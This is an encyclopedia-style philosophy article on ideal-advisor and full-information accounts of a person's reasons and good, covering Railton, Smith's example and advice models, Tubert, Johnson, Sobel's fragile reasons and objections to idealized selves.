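On the simple definition, A has no reason to look up the film times because A+ has no motive to look them up. Yet A+ might well want A to look them up, much as a strong swimmer may want a friend to take swimming lessons. The best-known repair of full-information accounts relies on what A+ wants for A, so A+ becomes A's advisor and A no longer has to copy what A+ would do.

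### Railton's formula

Railton proposed this repair in *Moral Realism* (1986), where he argued that there are objective facts about what is good for people and what is morally right. He imagines a person, A, who gains unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with complete and vivid knowledge of the laws of nature and of A's own body, mind, history and circumstances, and so becomes A+. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition, whereas Sidgwick would have asked what A+ now wants. In Railton's rough summary, a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

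Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick and also dehydrated, which travellers often cannot detect in themselves. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon help. Lonnie-Plus, his idealized self, knows all this and takes into account how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids. He might still want Lonnie to want them, or at least to drink them as if he did. If so, clear fluids are good for Lonnie, whatever Lonnie-Plus would choose to drink himself.

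In a footnote, Railton noted that A+, who wants no more information for himself, could still want to seek it if he had to take the place of A, his less informed self. He admitted that A+ might find it psychologically impossible to set aside his own present desires when considering A's situation. He called this a measurement problem, and noted that even asking people about their ordinary preferences tends to affect their answers. He thought this was a reason for caution in saying what people's interests are, but not for doubting that they have any.

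Railton also held that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of his dehydration, his tastes and the effects of different drinks, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink them. Lonnie-Plus wants this because of those same facts. Railton compared this to radioactive decay. If a sample of uranium has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate, a perfectly informed observer would be 20% confident that it will, but the observer's confidence does not give the uranium that chance. Lonnie can discover what is good for him without any idealized self. In Railton's story, he drinks the milk and feels worse, then happens to drink 7-Up and feels better. After enough trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad.

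As Sobel notes, this means that for Railton the wants of A+ track A's good but do not constitute it. The facts about Lonnie do roughly the job that molecular structure does in Lewis's account of a fragile glass. Railton's account is still open to the conditional fallacy, though, because it picks out the relevant facts as the ones A+ would use in deciding what to want for A. If A+ gave bad advice, the formula would pick out the wrong facts, so the advice still has to be right in every case. Railton suggested that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs could make it unnecessary to mention A+, but he did not claim to have one.

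### Smith's two worlds

Michael Smith applied the same idea to reasons for action. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), which Sobel quotes, Smith distinguished two possible worlds: the evaluated world, where the person has to act with all their real faults, and the evaluating world, where the same person is fully rational. What it is desirable for the person to do in the evaluated world depends on what their fully rational self would want them to do in that world.

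People often have wants of this kind. Someone who is sober at the start of a party may want to take a taxi home if they get drunk, although they would drive if they stayed sober. They form this want while sober, but it is about what to do when drunk.

Smith's 1995 paper *Internal Reasons* distinguishes two ways of using the fully rational self to define reasons:

*Example model: A has reason to do x if and only if A+ would want to do x in A+'s position.*

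*Advice model: A has reason to do x if and only if A+ would want A to do x in A's position.*

| | Example model | Advice model |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the want | A+ | A+ |
| Who is to act | A+ | A |
| In whose position | A+'s | A's |

Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's paper, explains the advice model as asking your better self "what he would do if he were me". The phrase is handy but easy to misread. If the better self turned into A, with all of A's confusion, he would do whatever A does. Railton's talk of A+ finding himself in A's condition has the same ambiguity. The advice model requires A+ to have, while still ideal, a want about what to do in A's position, which A+ does not occupy.

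This is also why the general argument for a false "no" fails against the advice model. A+ still has no wish to look up the film times, but can want the uninformed A to look them up, because the two wants are about different situations.

### The squash player

Smith argues for the advice model mainly with the case of a squash player, which he adapted from Gary Watson's 1975 paper *Free Agency*. The player has lost so humiliatingly that he wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. This desire comes entirely from anger and frustration, so he would not have it if he were fully rational. He would instead want to show good sportsmanship by striding over and shaking the winner's hand. But because the actual player does have the desire, he has reason to keep away from the winner.

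On the example model, the real player therefore has reason to walk over and shake hands. But he is still furious, and if he got that close he would hit the winner. On the advice model, A+ knows this and wants him to smile politely and leave as soon as possible. Smith thinks the example model goes wrong in cases like this because what people have reason to do can depend partly on their own irrationality. In a later paper with Philip Pettit, which Tubert quotes, Smith went further and said the loser has no reason at all to walk over.

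The strength of the loser's reason to leave depends on how likely he is to lose control. Suppose that shaking hands is worth 5 to him, leaving politely is worth 0, and hitting the winner is worth −95. If the probability that he loses control is *q*, walking over is worth 5(1 − *q*) − 95*q* on average, which is 5 − 100*q*. Walking over is worth 5 for A+, who would never lose control, but for the loser it is worse than leaving whenever *q* is above 5%. So leaving may be his best choice even if he would probably behave himself. Pettit and Smith's stronger claim seems right only if he is almost certain to hit the winner, since at a risk of 10% the chance to be a good sport is still a reason to walk over, though the risk outweighs it.

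The advice model also handles the earlier cases. A+ does not need to look up the film times but would want A, who does not know them, to do so. A+ may prefer the expensive wine but would want A, who cannot taste the difference, to buy the cheap one. A+ would want A to leave the biscuits in the shop, knowing that A cannot stop at one. Sobel calls the change a clear improvement on Sidgwick, Brandt and Williams. One can accept this change without agreeing with Railton or Smith about what makes A+ ideal.

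### When a want is useful but its object is not

Smith asks what A+ would want A to do, whereas Railton's formula is mainly about what A+ would want A to want. Sobel points out that wanting something can be useful even if getting it is not. Suppose that A, who is lonely and unfit, would start playing tennis every week if he wanted to win the local cup. A+ might then want A to want the cup. In that case, Railton's formula implies that the cup is good for A, though having it would not benefit him. He would benefit from the exercise and the company, which he might never have aimed at.

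Railton's alternative wording, about what A+ would want A to seek, doesn't solve this problem, because A+ also wants A to seek the cup. Sobel suggests using the kind of life A+ wants A to have instead. This solves the tennis player's case, since A+ wants him to have a life with exercise and friends but doesn't care whether he wins the cup.

What an advisor recommends can also differ from what the advisor wants the person to do. Eric Wiland, in an example that Tubert discusses, describes a therapist who recommends that a couple abstain from sex to get them to have more of it. If reasons depend on what A+ would recommend, the couple seem to have reason to abstain, which is the opposite of what the therapist wants for them. Tubert replies that the therapist is treating the couple by manipulating them rather than advising them. On this view, the wants that matter are those A+ would express in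 sincere advice to the rational part of A. This reply could also help with the cup, because an advisor who was open about the point of wanting it would have to mention the exercise and the company.

### What the advisor has to accept

An advisor has to take some of A's traits as given. In the squash case, A+ takes the loser's temper as given and recommends something a calmer person would not need to do. But if A+ accepted everything about A, including every mistaken desire, A+ would have nothing left to correct.

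Smith accepts that ordinary preferences can be part of a person's circumstances. In an example that Tubert quotes, one person prefers wine and another prefers beer. The wine drinker says that the very good wine at the local wine bar is a reason to go there. The beer drinker can rightly answer that this may be a reason for the wine drinker, but not for him.

Smith especially needs this concession because, as Overton explains, Smith believes that good reasoning would eventually lead everyone to the same desires, however different their desires were at the start. This may seem to imply that everyone should go to the same bar. By counting the preference as a circumstance, Smith can hold that all fully rational people would agree on what a beer drinker should do and what a wine drinker should do. Overton doubts that reasoning would produce such complete agreement, and sees no obvious reason why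 it could not leave some of a person's arbitrary desires unchanged.

Not every desire can have this status, because the man with the glass of petrol also prefers to drink it. Tubert complains that Smith provides no way to tell which traits count as circumstances. She proposes to draw the line between motivated and unmotivated desires, a distinction Thomas Nagel used for another purpose. A motivated desire depends rationally on other desires. Someone may want to take the number 5 bus only because they want to go to the beach and believe the bus goes there. An unmotivated desire does not depend on another desire in this way, as when someone wakes up with a strong desire to be at the beach.

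Reasoning can show that a motivated desire is mistaken. The bus might not go to the beach, or the person might no longer want to go there but still want to catch the bus out of habit. A person who wants a challenge may decide to climb Aconcagua, the highest mountain in the Andes, without realising how gruelling the climb is or how badly it fits with their other desires. Tubert thinks unmotivated desires are not open to this sort of criticism, so the advisor has to accept them. Her version of the advice model is:

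*A has reason to do x in circumstances C if and only if A+ would advise A to do x in C, where C includes A's abilities and unmotivated desires.*

Here A+ only has to reason soundly and have the relevant information. The rule gives the right answer about the petrol, since the desire to drink it is a motivated one that rests on a false belief. It also explains why A should not pay for the expensive wine, since the refined taste belongs to A+, who has to advise on the basis of A's own tastes. Someone who has never tried pineapple may still have reason to try it, if they like pleasant food in general.

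Tubert's account does less well with the squash player. The loser's desire to hit his opponent does not seem to depend on any other desire, so Tubert's advisor, A+, has to accept it, just as it accepts a craving for pickles. Tubert thinks such a craving can give a person a reason to eat some pickles, so it would seem to follow that the loser has some reason to hit the winner. Tubert could answer that A+ would never advise it, because the loser has other desires that matter more to him. She says something similar about a person who wants a round square and believes that one could exist. A+ has to accept this desire as a circumstance but is unlikely to recommend acting on it. But an outweighed reason is normally still a reason, and it is odd to think the loser has even a weak reason to smash someone in the face. Smith avoids this result because the desire disappears when he imagines the loser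 calm.

A trait can be part of A's circumstances in two ways. A+ treats a liking for beer as something to satisfy, but a bad temper as something to plan around, like rain. Tubert's rule counts both traits as circumstances but doesn't determine which treatment each should get.

In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) raises a difficulty about tastes a person might acquire. David is miserable in a foreign city and thinks of turning on the radio, which has only boring news. He does not know about a music festival near his apartment. Full information might turn the idealized David into a music fan who wants David to go, but Zhuang objects that going would not benefit David if he has no feeling for music. This is a good objection to the example model, but on the advice model the idealized David knows how David would react to the festival and has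 no reason to send him if he would be bored.

Zhuang anticipates that Railton might rely on David's present desires, and objects that David's good would then depend on his state of mind and so would not be objective. Railton can probably accept this dependence, since he lists Lonnie's existing tastes among the facts that determine what is good for Lonnie. He wants a person's good to be objective in the sense that a thing can be good for Lonnie whether or not anyone thinks it is, and that is compatible with its depending on what Lonnie likes.

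Ignorance is harder to classify than taste. If A+ only wants A to have the best possible evening, A+ will want A to turn up for the film at the right time without checking. A+ will want A to look up the time only if A+ treats A's ignorance as part of A's position. But an advisor cannot always treat ignorance this way. Tubert thinks a person can have a reason to take the number 5 bus even if they do not realise it is the quickest way to the beach. If A+ accepted their ignorance there, A+ would advise them to look at a bus map instead.

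The idealized self in the advice model can therefore recommend either what Rawls called the objectively rational plan or the subjectively rational one, depending on whether A's ignorance counts as part of A's circumstances. A defender of the model has to say which kind of reason it is meant to define, or else apply it separately to each.

### Whether the two models are really one

Robert Johnson defended the example model in a 1997 paper. He argued that it can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms, and that the advice model faces a dilemma. If the advice model connects reasons only with advice, it is not a form of internalism, which connects reasons with motivation. If it does connect them with motivation, it collapses into the example model. In his view, Smith had only proposed a less ambitious idea of practical rationality.

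Whether advice can motivate is a separate question, but the charge of collapse is plausible in the squash case. A defender of the example model can give A+ the loser's temper. This A+ reasons well and has all the facts, including the fact that he will lose control if he goes near the winner, so he would want to leave. If the real loser copies him, the loser does exactly what Smith's advisor would recommend. Such an A+ is coherent, since people who cannot trust their tempers often plan around them sensibly. Smith's best-known example therefore does not show that anyone needs the advice model.

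Tubert considers a similar challenge to her own version, that once A's abilities are part of the circumstances, one might drop the advisor and ask only what A would conclude after deliberating soundly. She replies that A's limitations may include being unable to deliberate soundly. Without the advisor, one would have to imagine what a sound deliberator would do when not deliberating soundly. Williams had made much the same point against McDowell, arguing that an ideally virtuous person cannot be in A's circumstances if they include moral imperfection.

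This reply works better for the film times than for the squash match. A+ knows all the relevant facts, including when the film starts, so A+ cannot be in A's position. But A+ can want someone in that position to look up the time. Similarly, no sound deliberator shares the condition of Robertson's Emma, who cannot deliberate soundly about anything, but one could want her to take the pill. The two models can agree when A+ can have the weakness that gives A the reason, but only the advice model gives the right answer when becoming A+ would remove that weakness.

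Tubert grants that the models are similar, because the advisor just stands for a possible world in which A deliberates soundly about what to do in the actual world.

García Duque (2019), in *The concept of 'rationality' in the practical sphere*, reaches Johnson's conclusion by a different argument. He argues that nothing prevents the fully rational self from advising the loser to shake hands. Sports teach people self-control, and many politicians and professional athletes manage to behave well whatever they feel. If the loser can have second thoughts about his violent desire, he may also be able to follow the best advice. The rational self would then recommend what it would do itself, and García Duque concludes that the distinction between the models is "artificial".

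He is right that many losers have enough self-control to shake hands, and that the models agree about them. But Smith stipulates that his loser lacks that self-control. Tubert had already considered whether A+ might advise the handshake even if A could not manage it, and she thinks that would not be advice. Nobody would advise a friend who is late for work to spread their wings and fly there. People may wish that a friend could keep calm after losing, but once they realise that the friend cannot, they advise something else.

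García Duque also finds it suspicious that the advisor would do one thing and recommend another, whereas the rational self in the example model is consistent. But the advisor isn't being inconsistent, just as a sober driver isn't being hypocritical when he tells a drunk friend to take a taxi.

His more troubling observation is that the advisor might tell the loser to leave for any of several reasons: the loser cannot control himself, he is unwilling to follow hard advice, or the advisor is simply choosing the advice the loser is most likely to accept. Tubert's formula allows for what A cannot do, but it does not mention what A could do and won't. If A+ must also accept unwillingness, people can escape a reason by being stubborn enough. A student who could revise for an exam but never will would have no reason to revise. Suppose instead that A+ must ignore unwillingness, and that the loser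 could restrain himself but won't. A+ will then advise him to walk over and shake hands, and he will hit the winner.

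## Whether advice still connects with the person's own motivation

The advice model works because A+ can want A to look up the film times without wanting to look them up itself. But this also means that A can have a reason that no version of A is inclined to act on. Full-information accounts of reasons attracted many philosophers because they tie reasons to what can move the person. If A would do something after learning the facts and thinking clearly, then A already cares about something that could lead A to do it. It is less obvious that A already cares about such a thing when A+ wants A, who is in a different position, to do it.

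### Williams's explanation condition

Williams's internalism limits people's reasons to what they could reach by sound deliberation from their existing motivations. He supported this view with what Sobel calls the explanation condition. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams held that people must be able to act on their reasons, and that when they do, the reason helps explain the action.

Williams used the condition against Owen Wingrave's family, who think that Owen has a reason to join the army whether or not he cares about the family's military tradition. Williams answered that even if this were true, it could never by itself explain anything Owen did, including joining the army, because only something that motivates a person can explain what they do intentionally. Owen might enlist because he came to believe that the tradition was a reason, but he would then have a new motive, and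 an internalist could agree that he had a reason. Williams thought the family had to claim that correct deliberation would give Owen this motive whatever he cared about beforehand, and he could not see what existing motive that deliberation would start from.

The condition requires only that people could act on their reasons, not that they do act on them or even know about them. As Tubert points out, Williams thought the man with the glass of petrol had a reason not to drink it, though he did not know what it contained.

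A lot depends on what "could" means here, and Sobel tries several readings. If it only has to be possible for A to do the thing, the condition is plausible but doesn't rule out the family's claim that Owen has a reason to enlist, since he is able to enlist. If it has to be possible for the reason to move A, the condition is still too weak, because almost anything might move A after brain surgery. If the reason has to be able to move A through sound deliberation from A's present motivations, the condition rules out the family's claim, but it now restates internalism and so cannot be an argument for it.

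The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that Williams's argument, as usually reconstructed, has no force for anyone who denies at the outset that a reason must be able to motivate. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, agrees that the argument is "perplexingly weak" on the standard interpretations, but thinks everyone has misunderstood it. The condition that a reason must be able to motivate has some appeal even if it cannot prove internalism, because reasons are supposed to guide people, and it is odd to say someone has a reason that could never guide them.

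### Johnson's dilemma

Robert Johnson's 1997 criticism of Smith began from this connection with motivation. In a passage that Tubert quotes, Johnson calls A+'s desire an "advising" desire, meaning a desire that A should do something. It doesn't imply that anyone desires to do it. In the film example, A+ has no wish to look up the time, and A, who is in a hurry, may not have thought of it.

In his 1999 paper *Internal Reasons and the Conditional Fallacy*, Johnson turned this into a dilemma for internalists generally. An internalist can hold that A has a reason to do something only if A would be motivated to do it if fully rational. This keeps the tie to motivation but commits the conditional fallacy, since A may have the reason only because A is ignorant or irrational. The internalist can avoid the fallacy by changing the conditional, for example to one about what A+ would want A to do. But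 then it no longer follows that the reason could explain anyone's acting on it, which was one of the main grounds for internalism.

Michael Brady, Mark van Roojen and Joshua Gert replied to Johnson, who later answered them. Van Roojen proposed idealizing A less. If A learns only that a wrong guess would spoil the evening, and not when the film starts, A will want to look up the time, so the same person has both the reason and the motive. Teresa Robertson thinks Williams never required full information or full rationality, and she notes that Johnson seems to read him as if he did. If she is right, the dilemma is a serious problem for Smith, whose A+ is fully rational, but Williams can escape it in ordinary cases.

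### Fragile and superfragile reasons

Sobel reached some of Johnson's conclusions independently in 2001. Johnson preferred the example model, whereas Sobel kept the advice model and gave up the explanation condition.

Sobel calls a reason fragile if A has it but A+ lacks it, because becoming ideally informed destroys it. A's reason to look up the film times is fragile, and so is the squash player's reason to leave the court. Sobel suspects that fragile reasons are common, since turning a real person into an ideal advisor takes extreme changes.

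Sobel also imagines a food with a distinctive taste that people are glad to have tried once but never want again. A+ knows the taste and would recommend it to A, who has never had it. But A+ has no reason to taste it again, and A cannot yet appreciate what is good about it. Sobel thinks this might be an example of what he calls a superfragile reason, where people can appreciate how the act would serve A's motivations only when they no longer have the reason, so nobody can be moved by the reason while they have it.

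Sobel concludes that the explanation condition is false, and that internalism is therefore false too. He is still a subjectivist, because he thinks a person's reasons come from that person's own motivations. A has reason to try the food because of something about A, but the reason does not have to be capable of moving A. A subjectivist can still deny that Owen has a reason to enlist without asking what could explain his enlisting, because enlisting would serve nothing that Owen cares about. Fragile reasons count as external reasons by Williams's definition, and Sobel thinks subjectivists should accept this.

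### Teresa Robertson's reply

Teresa Robertson argues that Sobel has not refuted Williams. A counterexample would need a fact that gives A a reason to act but could not move A to act in any possible situation where A deliberates soundly from A's actual motivations. Fragile reasons are not generally like this. If A's ignorance of some subject is a reason to go to the library, A+ lacks that reason because A+ is not ignorant. But A could notice this ignorance and go to the library because of it.

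Teresa Robertson's answer about the food depends on which fact gives A the reason to try it. Sobel says that considering the taste itself could never move anyone to try the food. But A has never had the taste and is not considering it, so the taste itself cannot be what gives A the reason. Robertson thinks the reason is that the food has a singular taste A has never experienced. A could learn this from a friend and try the food because of it.

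One could alter the example so that only tasting the food can reveal that its taste is singular. Teresa Robertson replies that stipulating that something is impossible doesn't make it so. She has some sympathy for a suggestion she remembers from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that perhaps only raising a child can show someone that the experience is valuable, but she thinks it is not strictly true. In a later reply to her, Sobel described superfragile reasons more generally, as reasons that people need first-hand experience to appreciate. Tubert doubts that there are any. Someone who has not had an experience may be unable to know what it is like, but a person they trust could still convince them that it is worth having.

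Suppose that there are superfragile reasons after all. Teresa Robertson argues that they would still not contradict internalism, because the two claims have different logical forms. Let P be "this fact gives A a reason to act" and Q be "this fact moves A to act", and let ◇ mean "possibly". Leaving aside the requirement that A deliberate soundly, the claims are:

*Superfragile reason: P and Q cannot both be true, or ¬◇(P ∧ Q).*

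*Internalism: if P is true, then Q is possible, or P → ◇Q.*

Her analogy uses a table called Albert. Some philosophers think that a table could have come from slightly different matter, for instance if the carpenter had picked up a different nail. Suppose that Albert came from one hunk of matter but could have come from another that differs by a single molecule. Albert could not have come from both hunks, because no table has two material origins, but it doesn't follow that Albert could not have come from the second. Similarly, even if no possible situation contains both A's reason and the motive to act on it, some possible situation may still contain the motive without the reason.

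The logic is correct, but it protects Williams only on one reading of him. In a later paper he wrote that if A has a reason to do something, it must be possible for A to do it "for that reason". This could mean that A must be able to act on the fact while it is still a reason. P and Q would then have to be possible together, which a superfragile reason rules out. The weaker reading also loses much of the condition's appeal, because it is not much use to A that a fact could have moved A in circumstances where it was no longer a reason. Teresa Robertson's points about the library and the food help Williams more than her point about logical form, because in both cases A acts on the reason while having it. She thinks a different case, Emma's pill, may be a real counterexample.

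### Keeping advice within A's reach

Tubert tries to keep both the advice model and the explanation condition. She thinks "could" should not cover every possible world, since almost anything moves A in some world or other, and should not be so narrow that people have only the reasons they already recognise. Her version of the condition is:

*A consideration gives A a reason to do x in circumstances C only if there is a possible world where A does x in C because that consideration motivates A.*

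The circumstances include A's capacities and unmotivated desires, so they exclude worlds in which a surgeon gives A new desires, but not worlds in which A learns a new fact, such as which bus is the quickest way to the beach. Tubert replies to Johnson that this advice is connected with motivation because the advisor has to start from A's own unmotivated desires.

Tubert argues that good advice will always satisfy the condition. Pettit and Smith had proposed that some reasons are external, those where A+ wants A to do something but A lacks the capacity to recognise and respond to this fact. Tubert replies that A+ has to treat this incapacity as part of A's circumstances, just as A+ treats the squash player's temper. Once A+ realises that A cannot respond to the consideration, A+ will no longer advise acting on it. Williams had similarly said that "I cannot" acts as a "stopper" on advice.

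This seems right when A cannot do the thing at all. But sometimes A can do it, just not for the reason that makes it worth doing. Mark Schroeder's example is Nate, who loves successful surprise parties and can't stand unsuccessful ones. A surprise party is waiting for him in the living room. He seems to have a reason to go in, and nothing prevents him from doing so. Yet if anyone tells him about the party, it will no longer be a surprise and he won't want to go. A+ would surely still want Nate to go in, and a tactful advisor would not tell him why.

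Kate Manne (2014) connected advice with motivation more directly, by having A hear the advice. She held that A has a reason to do something only if A would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal conversation with a wise and well-informed human advisor. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, objects that the conversation can destroy the motive. He imagines an extreme introvert who has seen nobody for a long time and is starting to feel lonely. An old friend is in town, so she has an excellent reason to call. But any conversation exhausts her for weeks, and after talking to the advisor she would want no more company.

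Manne had anticipated some cases of this sort. The man with the glass of petrol has a reason to find out what is in it, although he would have no wish to find out once an advisor had told him. She solves this by considering a shorter conversation, in which the advisor says only that the drink is not what he thinks it is. He would then want to know more. Hyun accepts this reply but points out that it doesn't help the introvert, because even the shortest conversation would wear her out. Hearing good advice can therefore remove the motive to follow it, so Manne's definition commits the conditional fallacy in a new place.

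### Acting for a reason without knowing what it is

In *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, Simon Robertson (2019) defends what he calls the Practicality Thesis, the claim that people can act for any reason they have. He notes that many externalists accept it as well as internalists. Nate looks like a clear counterexample because he cannot go into the living room with the thought that a surprise party is waiting for him.

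Simon Robertson replies that Nate could act for that reason on the basis of a different thought. Several facts usually combine to give someone a single reason. Ann's reason to take an umbrella may consist of the facts that it is raining, that she is going out, and that she would hate to arrive at a party soaked. If she takes the umbrella thinking only about the rain, she still acts for that reason. Similarly, a friend could truthfully tell Nate that he will enjoy himself in the living room, or just that he has a reason to go there. If Nate goes in because of what his friend said, he acts for the reason the friend had in mind, and the party gives him that reason.

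A critic may find this connection too loose, since Nate could go in with the same thought even if his friend were lying and there were no party. Simon Robertson replies that Nate would then not be acting for a genuine reason, because there would be none. When there is a party, the party makes the friend's statement true.

This answer is convincing if the friend says that Nate will enjoy himself, because Nate then knows something good about going in. It is weaker if the friend says only that there is some reason to go in. Williams allowed that people sometimes act on the word of a trusted authority, but he called these cases "secondary" and thought that in the basic case a person acts on a specific consideration. If trust is always enough, A can act on nearly any advice from an A+ whom A trusts, and the explanation condition rules out very little. Simon Robertson denies that this makes his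 thesis trivial. As an internalist, he thinks some acts are so remote from what a person cares about that no description of them could move that person.

He applies the same approach to Archie, an example from Elijah Millgram. Archie is so insensitive that he would upset the mourners at a funeral, which gives him a reason to stay away. Millgram argued that if Archie could appreciate this reason, he would be sensitive enough not to have it. Simon Robertson objects that insensitivity comes in degrees. A man may know that he tends to make hurtful remarks and still be unable to stop himself. He might see why he should stay away by remembering how he feels when others upset him. Or someone might explain that his own life is going badly because he offends everyone he meets, and that it will improve only if he learns to treat people well for their sake.

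Archie could also be a man whom none of this would move. Simon Robertson accepts that such a man has no reason to stay away for the mourners' sake, even though it would be better if he did. Robertson compares him to a wild creature that eats people's food. The people will go hungry, but nobody thinks their hunger gives the creature a reason to stop.

### What each side gives up

The advice model does not obviously lead to the same verdict about this last Archie. Millgram describes his life as worse because of his insensitivity, so an idealized Archie might want him to stay away for his own good. He could also stay away, perhaps because there is something on television. To preserve the explanation condition, a defender of the advice model has to add, as Tubert does, that A+ recommends only what A could do for the right reason. This restriction rules out some advice that would have benefited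 A, and it implies that people who are insensitive enough to a reason do not have that reason.

Someone who follows Sobel can say that Archie and Nate both have their reasons without having to find a thought on which each could act. But this allows reasons that the people who have them can never act on, and it gives up Williams's argument against Owen's family. Sobel can still disagree with the family, but he needs another argument that reasons depend on what a person cares about. Internalists who keep the example model, as Johnson preferred, have to make A+ less ideal, so that A+ still has the ignorance or weakness that gives A the reason.

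Losing the connection with a person's motivation is less of a problem for accounts of what is good for that person. A surprise party can be good for Nate even if he could never go to it knowingly, and few people would deny this. In a passage that Sobel quotes, Railton did say it would be "intolerably alienated" to suppose that a person's good might fail to engage him in any way. But Nate will enjoy the party once he is there, and A+ already wants him to have it.

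## How idealization can distort the advice itself

What A+ wants for Nate is good for him, but the advice model doesn't guarantee this. The model changes what A+'s wants are about, but A+ has still absorbed a vast amount of information and perhaps imagined living many different lives, which could change how A+ feels about A.

### The same mistake one level up

Written out in full, the ideal-advisor account of a person's good is:

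*X is good for A if and only if, were A to become A+, A+ would want A to have X in A's actual position.*

The general arguments for a false "no" and a false "yes" apply when the "if" part would change the fact being defined. Here it would not, because whether cheap wine suits A in A's actual position does not depend on the palate A would have as A+. But the "if" part can still change the want that the definition relies on.

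A cold thermometer dipped into a thimbleful of hot water cools the water, so it gives the wrong temperature for the water as it was. The simple full-information account fails in a similar way. An ideal-advisor account is more like a thermometer that heat damages, which gives a wrong reading although the water stays the same. The account gives a false "no" when:

1. X would benefit A as A actually is.
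2. Becoming A+ changes A's attitudes, so that A+ does not want A to have X.
3. This change of attitude does not come from learning what X would do for A.

The definition gives a false "yes" when becoming A+ causes A+ to want something for A that would do A no good. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an informed self who goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. This A+ would like A to convert too, so the definition implies that converting is good for A. Or A+ might want a life of leisure for itself and one of hard work for A. Shemmer thinks this would show only that A+ has a perverse desire to see A suffer.

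A defender could reply that A+'s wants, unlike a thermometer's readings, cannot be mistaken, because they determine what is good for A rather than measure it. But the reason for consulting A+ is that A+ is A with certain mistakes corrected. If becoming informed also gives A+ a want that corrects no mistake, that reason does not support counting it. Lonnie-Plus's advice about clear fluids should count, because it comes from learning about Lonnie's dehydration.

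### Advisors who disagree

How often advice goes wrong in this way depends on what it takes to become A+. Sobel came to prefer the advice model to the example model, but had earlier argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that defining well-being by informed preferences is unworkable. Muehlhauser and crazy88 summarise four of his objections, which they think may also threaten AI goals based on extrapolated volition.

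The first problem is that A has too many idealized selves. People's values change over their lives, so a fully informed A aged 25 may give different advice from a fully informed A aged 65. Choosing one of these advisors seems arbitrary, and it would take an argument to show that they must all agree.

Combining their views requires a common scale. Suppose the younger advisor rates a career at sea at 9 and an office job at 5, while the older one rates them at 4 and 7. The scores add up to 13 for the sea and 12 for the office. But if each point on the older advisor's scale represents twice as strong a preference as a point on the younger one's, the office wins by 19 to 17. Knowing everything about the two careers would not settle how the scales compare. The same difficulty arises in comparing the well-being of two different people.

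Idealized selves can also disagree at a single time. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, describes Greenie, who wants health, happiness and good relationships, but wants above all to protect the environment. With full information she might favour life as a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a green-technology banker. She might even favour being an eco-terrorist, if she would find the planning stimulating and her comrades good company. If one idealized Greenie can appreciate all these lives equally, she cannot tell the actual Greenie which to choose. If each life appeals to a different idealized Greenie, some of these Greenies will horrify the others.

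A separate problem from the conditional fallacy arises when what A+ wants varies across the nearest worlds where Greenie becomes A+. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, "A+ would want Greenie to be a biologist" is true only if A+ wants this in all of those worlds. If A+ wants it in some of them and prefers banking in others, neither this conditional nor the matching one about banking is true, and the definition implies that neither career is good for her. For the same reason, "it would break if struck" is not true of Hájek's fragile glass, which has a 10% chance of surviving.

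*Against utilitarianism* is the writer gwern's reconstruction of Sobel's argument. One of its readers suggests that if informed selves disagree about two lives, the lives may be incomparable. This is a reasonable answer for careers, since a definition need not rank every pair of lives, but it is less comfortable when one of the advisors is a terrorist. Horne proposes that the actual Greenie should choose which idealized self to listen to, so that deciding what to do is partly deciding who to be. Horne recognises that this gives the final say to the person whose ignorance was the reason for idealizing.

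### Remembering many lives

Sobel's next two objections concern how A+ could find out what different lives are like. He argues that people can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can prevent a person from experiencing another without bias. For example, someone who remembers being a concert pianist cannot discover what it is like to hear a piano for the first time at forty. Sobel thinks the most plausible solution is amnesia, where A+ would live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end.

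The second objection is that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. Suppose one of the lives is a monk's, and his peace of mind comes from never doubting his faith. When A+ remembers this life along with several lives as a sceptic, the monk's peace may look like complacency. If A+ has learned that the monk's beliefs are false, this may be a correction. But A+ may also think less of the monk's life merely because remembering it among a thousand others is not peaceful. The conditional fallacy would then recur in A+'s judgement of the life, since becoming A+ would have changed that judgement without changing how good the life would be for A.

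The third objection is that the process might drive A+ insane, which is the crudest way idealization could spoil the advice. Muehlhauser and crazy88 note that requiring A+ to be sane may not help, because anyone similar enough to A to set the standard for A's good might go mad, leaving no suitable advisor. Gwern considers this worry anthropomorphic, because human psychology is only one of the psychologies that physics allows. A sane A+ is therefore possible, but a mind that could calmly absorb thousands of lives might have little in common with A.

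According to Gwern, Anton Tupa argues in a 2006 thesis that A+ doesn't need the experiences and could judge a life perfectly well from facts about it, without adopting the point of view of the person living it. This seems right about simple pleasures, since A+ can know, without ever having tasted pineapple, that A would love it. But A+ would then be judging by A's likely enjoyment, and A+'s own preferences would add little.

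Gwern replies that Sobel demands too much, because any way of judging lives will sometimes make mistakes. Stephen Campbell similarly accepts a ranking of lives that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Both replies are stronger support for using the informed self as a test of what is good for someone than for using it as a definition.

### The advisor who thinks A better off dead

Sobel's last objection is that A+, having known near-perfection, might judge A's life so limited that A would be better off dead. Sobel does not deny that death is sometimes best for a person, but he worries that A+ would recommend it because of the contrast between the two lives, even if A's life is well worth living. People can make the same mistake about their own future. Someone who imagines living with severe brain damage may compare that life with their current one and fail to see what would still be good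 about it.

This is the clearest case of idealization distorting the advice itself, because the experience that makes A+ an expert also makes A+ contemptuous of A. The advice model creates this problem. On the example model, A+ makes no such judgment about A and can simply want to go on living.

A comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and crazy88, 2013) traces the objection to people's tendency to judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Losses typically feel 2 to 2.5 times as bad as equal gains feel good. In experiments, these judgments can lead people to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any process that makes a person's preferences consistent would therefore have to replace them with judgments of the outcomes themselves.

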